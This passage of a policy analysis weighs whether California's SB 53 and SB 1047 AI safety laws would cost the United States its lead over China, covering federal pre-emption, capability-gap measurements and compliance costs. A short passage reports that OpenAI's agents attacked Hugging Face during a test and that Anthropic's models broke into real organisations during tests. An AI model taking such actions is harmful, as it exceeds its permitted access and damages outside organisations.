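- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state laws. States on it lose access to part of a federal broadband programme, and agencies may attach similar conditions to other grants.
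- The Federal Communications Commission must consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission must explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that alter a model's "truthful outputs".
- Two of the president's advisers must draft a law for Congress that would pre-empt state AI laws, leaving alone child safety, most rules on data centres, and states' own purchases of AI.

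The exemption for data centres is hard to square with the race. Developers need enormous amounts of computing power, and a state that holds up the construction of a data centre could delay them far more than a reporting rule would. The exemption makes better sense as politics, because many voters object to data centres near their homes. (Trump's advisers could still propose pre-empting state permitting rules that apply generally.)

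An early draft of the order criticised SB 53 by name. According to Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, the draft dismissed the "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a significant catastrophic risk, and blamed such laws on people pursuing a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Those passages were the closest the administration came to addressing premise 4, which compares a law's benefits with the loss in the race. If the risk is imaginary, the law has no benefit to justify even a tiny delay. The order Trump signed omits these passages. It criticises only Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, and asserts that state rules do harm without mentioning what they might prevent.

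Bullock thought the deletion changed federal action against SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". He also doubted that the legal challenges would succeed. The main theory, which Andreessen Horowitz set out in September 2025, is that state AI laws burden interstate trade too heavily. But in *National Pork Producers v. Ross*, the Supreme Court held that a state law is generally valid unless it deliberately favours the state's own businesses, and SB 53 treats developers alike wherever they are. An older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church*, lets courts strike down a neutral law whose burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. Bullock expected judges to leave that comparison to legislators, especially for a safety law.

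The China race has little bearing on either test. A Justice Department lawyer could cite it to show that the burden is serious, but the judge would still have to decide whether California had discriminated or had imposed a burden far out of proportion to the benefits. The other theory, that existing federal rules already override state laws, is weak because there are so few federal rules on AI.

The threat to broadband funding is more practical, with more than $21 billion of the programme at stake nationally. Venzke argued, in Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026), that the administration can't freely change the conditions of grants that Congress created. Even if it can, California is unlikely to give in. Bullock quoted two conservative commentators who had pointed out during the moratorium fight that rich states such as California and New York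 could do without the money, while small conservative states with large rural populations could not. The order may therefore put the most pressure on the states with the fewest frontier developers.

### What has the federal government done since?

These were the main federal steps up to December 2026. Most appear in two Broadband Breakfast articles, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) and *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

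| Date (2026) | Step | Bearing on SB 53 | Quoted wording on competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | The Justice Department sets up the task force | It could sue California | "Global AI dominance" |
| 12 February | The White House opposes Utah's HB 286 | The bill resembled SB 53 | None |
| 20 March | The White House publishes a framework for legislation | Asks for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | None |
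| 24 April | The Justice Department joins a suit against Colorado's AI law | None directly | "The AI race" |
| 4 June | Two House members release a draft bill | States could not enforce laws on model development for three years | None |
| 1 July | The Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement on pre-emption | Concerns laws like Colorado's | None |
| 23 July | The same two members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Would bar new state duties in the areas SB 53 covers | None |
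| 19 November | One of them proposes a weaker form of pre-emption | Stricter state laws would survive | None |

No federal lawsuit against SB 53 appears to have followed. Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026), a guide for companies, counted the law among those that the Commerce Department might list. The order also told the department to look for laws that force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which may be how the administration sees SB 53. In an early test of that theory, a federal district court refused to suspend a different California law, on disclosing training data, after Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

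In the Colorado case, the federal government invoked the AI race, but its legal claim did not depend on competition with China. Federal lawyers wrote that Colorado's law endangered the country's position as "the global AI leader" (Prentzel 2026, *Justice Department joins Elon Musk's xAI in effort to block Colorado AI*). In a press release, the department said that success "in the AI race" depended on removing barriers to innovation. Its legal claim, however, was that the law made companies discriminate by race and sex, in breach of the Fourteenth Amendment (Brenner 2026, *Federal Government Intervenes In Case Seeking To Invalidate Colorado AI Law*). The same claim would not work against SB 53, which does not deal with discrimination.

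Colorado replaced its law with a lighter one in May, before any judge had ruled. The suit may have made legislators act sooner, but they had been trying to amend the law anyway.

### The Utah bill

The clearest sign of what the White House thinks of laws like SB 53 comes from Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google, proposed HB 286. The bill would have applied to developers training models with more than 10^26 operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to the state within 15 days. These figures all match SB 53. Fiefia added a plan for protecting children from chatbots and a right for whistleblowers to sue.

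The White House told Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of Utah's Senate, in a memo that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. According to Roll Call, the one-page memo gave no legal reasons, and the quoted passages don't mention China. The bill, which had cleared a House committee without dissent, then died in the Senate.

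Utah's HB 286 is poor evidence for the patchwork complaint. A developer that had complied with SB 53 would already have done most of the work needed to comply with it, apart from the child protection plan. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market research group. With California's, that makes three state laws of roughly the same kind, far from fifty different ones. They surely differ in detail, and lawyers would need time to work through the differences, but it is hard to see how that would make a laboratory lose its lead.

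Sacks's figure of over 1,000 covered all state AI bills, whatever their subject. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* reported, citing Brookings, that most of the bills proposed in 2025 concerned matters such as deepfakes or telling people that they are talking to a machine. These might be a nuisance to a start-up selling a chatbot, but they have little bearing on how quickly OpenAI or Google can train its next model.

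Federal pressure may still have had some effect on legislators. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Babwah Brennen (2026) reports that 29 states passed AI laws between January and 1 July 2026, down from 39 in the same period of 2025. The number of laws fell much less, from 121 to 109, and states turned towards child safety and data centres, which the order had marked as safe from federal override. He could not find a simple link between these changes and party or the broadband money at stake.

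### Would Congress replace SB 53 or keep it?

The moratorium proposed in Congress in 2025 offered no federal safety rules to replace the state ones. In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released a draft bill that did. It would have required large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In effect, the draft would have suspended SB 53 and put similar federal rules in its place.

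People who wanted stronger rules criticized the draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group complained it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states wrote to oppose a three-year freeze of this kind. They feared that technology companies would "weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

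Meanwhile, the White House was discussing a different bargain with Congress, in which members would accept limits on state AI laws in return for support on children's online safety, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026). If the China argument alone had persuaded many members, the administration would have had less need to offer them something else.

Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers only developers training models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in both California bills, and would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on them for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Risk transparency and incident reporting are the core of SB 53. The word "new" could be read to spare laws already in force, but the act would probably keep California from strengthening its own, for example by restoring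 the audits that SB 1047 would have required.

In November, Trahan proposed to replace this with "floor preemption", under which a federal law sets a minimum and overrides only weaker state laws. SB 53 would then remain in force wherever it protected people more than the federal law did. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the change and that Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

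A federal minimum standard would do little for someone who believes that differing state laws will make the country lose its lead in AI, because states could still set different rules above the minimum. It suits Newsom better, since he promised when he signed SB 53 to align California's rules with federal ones that were at least as strong. Courts would find it hard in some cases to decide whether a state or federal rule protects people more. For instance, a state might require faster reports of fewer incidents.

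### The race and the chip sales

The administration's chip policy seems inconsistent with its use of the China race argument. In December 2025, the month of the executive order, it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Using licensing records released by a Republican committee chairman, Lau and colleagues reported that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000. Newsom's working group had listed models from both companies among the noteworthy frontier models of early 2025.

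An H200 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at most, in the number format that developers commonly use for training. If Tencent's 150,000 chips were all H200s and ran at 40 percent of that speed, they would pass SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations in about 19 days. An American company's duty to publish a safety framework seems very unlikely to help Tencent as much as that computing power would.

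Defenders of chip sales to China usually argue that Chinese developers who depend on American chips will spend less on Chinese ones, so the money will go to Nvidia rather than Huawei, its main Chinese rival. This is a serious argument, and it is consistent with wanting to win a race if winning means selling the hardware that everyone else builds on. But a Californian reporting law for model developers scarcely affects that race. Someone who opposes SB 53 because China might build the best model first would need to defend the sales on other grounds.

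The sales have probably not helped China yet. None of the approved chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to the country. So the charge is about the officials' reasoning, and the race argument could be true even if they act as if it weren't.

Many in Congress have instead moved toward restricting China's access to chips. By November, members of both parties were trying to add restrictions to the next defence bill, including a permanent ban on selling China the most advanced chips or letting it use them remotely. The Commerce Department had also just acted against Chinese developers who rented restricted chips through data centres abroad. SB 1047 would have dealt with a similar problem inside the United States by requiring identity checks on customers of large computing clusters. SB 53 has no such requirement.

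### Who had changed their minds by the end of 2026?

Wiener had earlier asked Congress to leave California alone, but in February 2026, while running for Nancy Pelosi's seat, he told a conference in Washington that SB 53 would make a good national standard. He called it "absurd" for the federal government to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). He also said outside audits might return to California under its next governor. He did not mention China in his reported remarks, nor had he in his replies to opponents in 2024.

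A national version of SB 53 would fully resolve the complaint about a patchwork of state laws if it replaced the state versions. Wiener could have argued this, and also that a single American standard would answer Trump's point about China's single authority, but he based his case on protecting the public.

CCIA, the trade association whose coalition had warned in 2024 that SB 1047 would let "other countries" dominate AI, now argued mainly about money. Its chief economist estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, nearly all from extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster. The estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, asked for "a harmonized national approach" at a debate on 1 December 2026 and said that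 inconsistent rules would fall hardest on small businesses. His example of conflicting state laws was about checking users' ages online, and his reported remarks do not mention China.

Fiefia, who debated him, thought that Washington should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept control of matters such as deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. But he objected to a three-year freeze, because "three years is a lifetime in AI", and planned to reintroduce his own frontier bill in the meantime.

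Opposing the White House had not hurt him with Republican voters. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5. One Utah primary is weak evidence, since voters may have had other reasons to prefer him, but the result would not have encouraged Republicans elsewhere to treat a state safety law as helping China.

The November elections also went badly for anyone hoping Congress would override the states. Technology companies had been putting millions of dollars into political funds for friendly candidates since at least 2025. But Democrats won the House and the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll doesn't show how many of those voters were thinking of China or electricity bills.

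## Does the evidence show that such rules would cost the United States its lead over China?

By most measurements from 2026, the best Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones. A law that delayed American releases by half a year could give China the lead, but a delay of a few days would barely change the gap. SB 53 seems likely to delay releases by days. SB 1047 is harder to judge because it never took effect and could have blocked a release altogether. Whether either bill was worthwhile also depends on how much it would have improved safety.

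### How far ahead is the United States?

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047 supported their claims about China with one newspaper article and one ranking of open models. By 2026 there was much better evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one index. Using models up to December 2025, it found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with a gap that ranged from four to fourteen months.

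In April 2026, CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks covering cyberattacks, software engineering, science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which had come out eight months earlier.

CAISI adapted its method from the scoring of school examinations. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results, then looks for the American model whose ability matches the Chinese model's. On its published scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.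 DeepSeek V4 Pro scored about 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI's figure is more trustworthy because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included private tests, which a developer can't easily train for. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* warned that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and disputed that the gap is widening, citing an index by the company Artificial Analysis on which it had stayed roughly constant. A constant gap would still leave the United States ahead, so this objection is more about the trend than about who is ahead.

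CAISI's second assessment, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), covered a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. It found that the model was about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from six months earlier and matched an Anthropic model from four months earlier on cyber tasks. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported a similar estimate from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

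The most recent estimate is slightly larger. In late November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cited an Epoch AI figure of six to seven months and reported that the gap might widen to nine, partly because of American limits on chip exports.

Other analysts have reported near parity, usually because they compared scores instead of dates. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the difference between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence found a 3 percent gap on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 9 percent in May. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) lists the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's best model and 83.4 for Anthropic's.

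A gap of 3 percent and a gap of seven months can both be correct, because the leading models' scores bunch together near the top on tests that are easy for all of them. In CAISI's results for May, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one set of mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of translating code from one programming language to another, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Averaging only tests like the first would make the two models look nearly equal.

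| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to 2025 | Best American and Chinese models on an index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models in five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models | About 6 months overall, 4 on cyber tasks |
| UK AISI, as reported by NDTV | Leading Chinese open-weight models and closed frontier models | 4 to 7 months |
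| Epoch AI, as reported by Ahmed in November 2026 | American and Chinese models | 6 to 7 months |
| Stanford, as reported by Caixin Global | Scores of the top models | 2.7 percent |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, as reported by The Business Times | Scores on LiveBench | 3 percent |

Rankings are even less stable than scores. Kimi K3, a model by the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, fell from third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). It went straight to the top of a popular coding leaderboard, but did much worse than the best American models when the British and American institutes jointly tested it on cyberattacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the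 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models.

Premise 1, that the race is close enough for small delays to matter, is partly right. A delay of several months could end a lead of four to eight months, but two weeks would use up only about 6 to 12 percent of it. Even David Sacks, who argued that the country must not slow down through excessive regulation, put the lead at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

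### Has the United States already lost the lead in open models?

The United States has probably lost its lead in open-weight models. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it was released. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, and that the United States had no competitive alternative at the price and performance customers wanted.

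In August 2024, Ion Stoica predicted that Chinese open models would overtake American ones within a year if SB 1047 became law. By August 2025, Chinese models seem to have been ahead anyway, although SB 1047 had not become law and SB 53 was not yet in force. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight model OpenAI released that month scored 139.6, while one Alibaba had released in July scored 145.3.

These figures show that American companies could lose this lead without a Californian law causing it. The House committee gave other causes, including low prices, the freedom to customise the models, and support from the Chinese state. Stoica could still reply that SB 1047 would have made the loss faster or more complete, and these figures don't rule that out.

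The committee also found that much of China's apparent progress "rests on capabilities extracted from American models". This practice, called distillation, involves training one model on another's answers. The Korea Times reported that the FBI and two other federal agencies accused Chinese developers on 8 September of doing it aggressively. The accusations come from officials and politicians who want to restrict Chinese AI, so they may overstate how much of the progress came from copying.

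If they are even partly right, though, a delay matters less than the China race argument assumes. A Chinese developer can't copy a model that nobody outside the American company can use. If a safety rule delays an American release by two weeks, it also delays the copying, and the lead shrinks by less than two weeks. The bills' security provisions would have done little to prevent this copying, because distillation requires only ordinary access to the model, not stolen weights.

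### Would the bills slow American developers down?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* estimates that SB 53 applies in full to only five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and says that much of the law codifies what the large developers already claimed to do. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, agrees that this is true of Anthropic but points out that the law would require more of developers with weaker safety practices, such as xAI, which critics had accused of opaque safety testing.

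The law probably covers xAI's models. Brookings claimed that no current model met the threshold of 10^26 operations, which it described as several orders of magnitude above current training runs. But Epoch AI estimates that training took about 3.5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 3 and 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, although it calls the second figure speculative. Its estimate for GPT-5, also speculative, is 6.6 × 10^25, which is below the threshold. xAI, which had the most catching up to do, may therefore also have had the models most clearly covered by the law.

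Besides adding paperwork, a threshold can slow companies by discouraging them from training larger models. Brookings mentioned critics who feared that developers would keep their models just below 10^26 operations to avoid the law. A company that did this would give up capability, as premise 2 of the China race argument predicts. But this would be a strange choice for a laboratory in a close race, since it would have to accept a weaker model than a rival's to avoid filing some reports.

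According to Brookings, some venture capital investors worried that customers and investors would come to expect safety reports from start-ups that the law does not cover, which would raise those start-ups' costs. Other investors saw good governance as a sign that a company was ready to grow. Even if the first group is right, few of these start-ups train frontier models, so the cost would fall mostly on companies outside the race that Epoch AI and CAISI measure.

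### Did American progress slow after January 2026?

There is no sign of it in the overall trend. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index had risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Its data run to the start of September 2026, eight months after SB 53 took effect. Between September 2024 and November 2025, before the law applied, the best score rose from 136.6 to 154.0, or about 15 points a year. (Epoch revises its scores slightly from one edition to the next, so a difference of one point a year means very little.)

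However, these figures are too imprecise to show a delay of the size that SB 53 might plausibly cause. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress adds about half a point. Epoch's range of uncertainty for a single model is much wider, running from 148.8 to 157.2 for GPT-5.2.

There are other reasons the comparison can't establish cause. Newsom signed the law three months before it took effect, so companies could have adjusted early, and some had followed similar practices for years. Rapid growth in the industry's funding and computing power could also have hidden a slowdown. And SB 53 covers nearly all the large American developers, which leaves few similar companies to compare them with.

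Chinese developers are the closest thing to such a group. If SB 53 had slowed only American developers, the gap should have narrowed in 2026. By the UK institute's figures, it did, from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, and a defender of the China race argument could reasonably cite this. But CAISI still measured an eight-month gap in May, and the estimate Ahmed reported in November was close to Epoch's average for earlier years. Chinese developers were also improving their methods and, if the federal agencies are right, copying American models, so even an undisputed narrowing would be hard to attribute to a reporting law.

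The clearest delays of 2026 followed safety incidents. In July, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into real organisations during tests, and the company wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

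These pauses complicate both sides' arguments. They suggest that an accident can delay a developer longer than a disclosure law does, and that OpenAI did not think a two-week pause would make it lose the race. But SB 53 had been in force since January and had not prevented the incidents, so it is hard to credit the law with saving any time.

The federal government could also delay a model's release. Axios reported that in June 2026 the Trump administration was still debating how Anthropic should release two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of safety and national security concerns. That same week, a new Chinese model was alarming Silicon Valley. The administration had condemned state rules for slowing the country down, but it evidently thought some models justified some delay.

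That episode also suggests what SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases might have done. If federal officials saw a serious danger in a new model, the company's lawyers would probably have worried about the ban too, and might have advised waiting. The delay might have lasted days or months, depending on how courts interpreted "unreasonable", which they never had to do because the governor vetoed the bill.

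### Do Chinese developers escape?

Chinese developers largely fall outside SB 53, partly because their models were trained with too little computation, a reason that opponents did not give. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, a twenty-fifth of the law's threshold. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took about 1.5 × 10^25, less than a sixth of the threshold, although Epoch calls that estimate speculative. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may have used more computation. An American company that used the same amount would also fall below the threshold, so the law favours small training runs over large ones wherever the developer is.

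The revenue test also exempts some Chinese companies from the fuller duties. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, well below SB 53's $500 million threshold. CAISI also says the company's revenue had doubled every year since 2022. At that rate it would pass $500 million in 2028. Alibaba and Tencent are far above the threshold, so whether the fuller duties apply to them depends only on the size of their models.

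California will find it difficult to enforce the law against a Chinese developer that crosses both thresholds, because companies in the state can use the developer's models even if it has no office, employee or bank account there. CAISI staff tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights from a public website and running the model on rented servers, and any company in California can do the same. An American firm that only runs a downloaded copy does not take on the developer's duties. A Chinese company with a subsidiary or a large cloud business in the United States would be more exposed to enforcement, because it would have assets or revenue there to lose.

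But premise 3 also requires that Chinese developers face a lighter burden overall, and they have rules at home too. Under measures China introduced in August 2023, a company must register its model and pass a security assessment before offering the public a generative AI service that can influence public opinion. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, explain that the company must show, among other things, that its model upholds "core socialist values", avoids discrimination and is reasonably transparent and reliable. A national standard from 2025, recommended but not compulsory, sets out tests for 31 categories of risk.

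| | SB 53 | China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Official check before release | None | Registration and a security assessment for many public services |
| Main concern | Mass casualties, very large losses and loss of control | Political content, discrimination, individual rights and security |
| Safety framework for catastrophic risk | Large developers must publish and follow one | Voluntary |
| Incident reports | Required | Required |

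The first row matters most in a race, because California lets a developer release a model without official approval, while a Chinese developer may have to wait for it. Brookings called California's approach "almost the mirror opposite" of China's, which it described as more prescriptive and centralised. A security assessment takes time whether officials are looking for political dissent or for help with biological weapons. How much it slows a company depends on how long officials take and how strictly they apply the rules.

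Chinese developers do seem to face lighter requirements on catastrophic risk. Zhang and colleagues wrote that China's existing rules mainly address content and security. They urged regulators to require evaluations of catastrophic risk and frameworks much like those in SB 53, which suggests that China did not already require them. Seventeen leading companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, voluntarily promised in December 2024 to test their models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves, without publishing the results.

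The institutes' tests support this. GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions about biology than the American models CAISI compared it with, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Such models also limit the benefits of California's law. If a Chinese company will release the weights of an equally dangerous model six months later, the law can only delay the danger. Six months might be enough time to repair vulnerable software or prepare for a new kind of attack, but the shorter the American lead, the shorter the delay. The argument that the race is very close is therefore a reason to doubt the law's benefits as well as to fear its drawbacks.

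### How much would compliance cost?

The figures in the rest of this section are invented for illustration, except those from the bills or the measurements above. Suppose a developer hires ten people to comply with the law and pays $400,000 a year for each. (California's Department of Justice expected to pay about $250,000 per person to enforce an earlier version of SB 53, and AI companies pay more than the state does.) The team would cost $4 million a year. That is 4 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, about the cheapest that SB 1047 would have covered, and 0.4 percent of the cost of a $1 billion run.

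If the company took the $4 million out of its computing budget, it would train its model with 4 percent less computation. Assuming the computation it uses for training normally quadruples every year, that would set the model back about eleven days. For the $1 billion run, the delay would be about one day. But a company with revenue above $500 million would probably pay for the team without cutting the training run.

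The conclusion changes if compliance needs a hundred people. They would cost $40 million, or 40 percent of the smaller run, which by the same calculation means a delay of more than four months. That would use up the American lead on the lowest measurements. SB 53's reports seem unlikely to need a hundred people at a company with only one modest training run. SB 1047's audits and its duty of reasonable care would have taken more work, but probably not ten times as much for a company that already tested its models.

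### When would a delay cost the lead?

How much a delay would reduce the American lead depends on whether it also slows research. If a law delays the release of every model by two weeks but research continues, the lead falls from, say, 30 weeks to 28 and stays there. If each delay also holds up work on the next model, the losses accumulate. With three new models a year, the United States would lose six weeks of progress annually, and a 30-week lead would be gone in five years. People who argue over whether two weeks matter may be disagreeing about whether research would slow.

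Premise 4 is that *d* × *L* is greater than *r* × *C*. Here *d* is how much the rules would raise the chance of a Chinese lead, *L* is how bad that lead would be, *r* is how much the rules would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe, and *C* is how bad that catastrophe would be. Measurements of the gap between US and Chinese AI help estimate only *d*, and only with further assumptions.

Suppose that without the law, the American lead three years from now follows a bell curve with an average and standard deviation of 30 weeks each. China would be ahead in about 16 percent of cases. Suppose also that the law lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. The law is worth having if *L* is less than *r*/*d* times *C*, which is the figure in the last column.

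| Assumed delay | Average lead after three years | Rise in the chance that China leads (*d*) | The law is worth having if a Chinese lead is less bad than |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day, once | 29.9 weeks | 0.12 points | 1.7 times the catastrophe |
| Two weeks, once | 28 weeks | 1.7 points | 0.12 times the catastrophe |
| Six weeks every year | 12 weeks | 18.6 points | 0.01 times the catastrophe |

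If the law delays the United States by one day, even someone who thinks a Chinese lead would be somewhat worse than the catastrophe should support it. If the delay is two weeks, a person should support the law only if they think the catastrophe would be more than eight times as bad as a Chinese lead. Two weeks matters, even compared with a seven-month lead, because the future size of the lead is so uncertain. In some possible futures, the race is close enough for a two-week delay to decide it.

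If the size of the U.S. lead is more certain, with a standard deviation of 10 weeks instead of 30, a two-week delay raises the chance of a Chinese lead by only about 0.12 percentage points. A one-day delay has the same effect when the standard deviation is 30 weeks.

The result is just as sensitive to the safety benefit. If the law lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 2 percentage points instead of 0.2, every figure in the last column becomes ten times larger. A two-week delay would then be acceptable to someone who thought a Chinese lead and a catastrophe about equally bad. So a stricter law is not necessarily worse, even for people who worry about China. SB 1047 might have been an example, since it would have caused more delay than SB 53 but could also have kept a dangerous model off the market.

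*L* and *C* are the hardest to estimate, and the debate in California produced almost nothing on either. A Chinese lead could mean that American companies sell fewer subscriptions for half a year, or that a rival government gains a lasting military advantage. A catastrophe, as SB 53 defines it, could be an accident that destroys a little over $1 billion of property, which most people would accept in exchange for keeping a military advantage, or an engineered pandemic that kills millions. Someone who compares the worst version of one with the mildest version of the other can argue for or against the rules without disputing any of the measurements.

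The example also assumes that Chinese developers work at the same speed whatever American developers do. If they partly depend on copying American models, a two-week delay might take only one week off the lead. That would roughly halve *d* and double how bad a Chinese lead would have to be before it outweighed the law's benefits.
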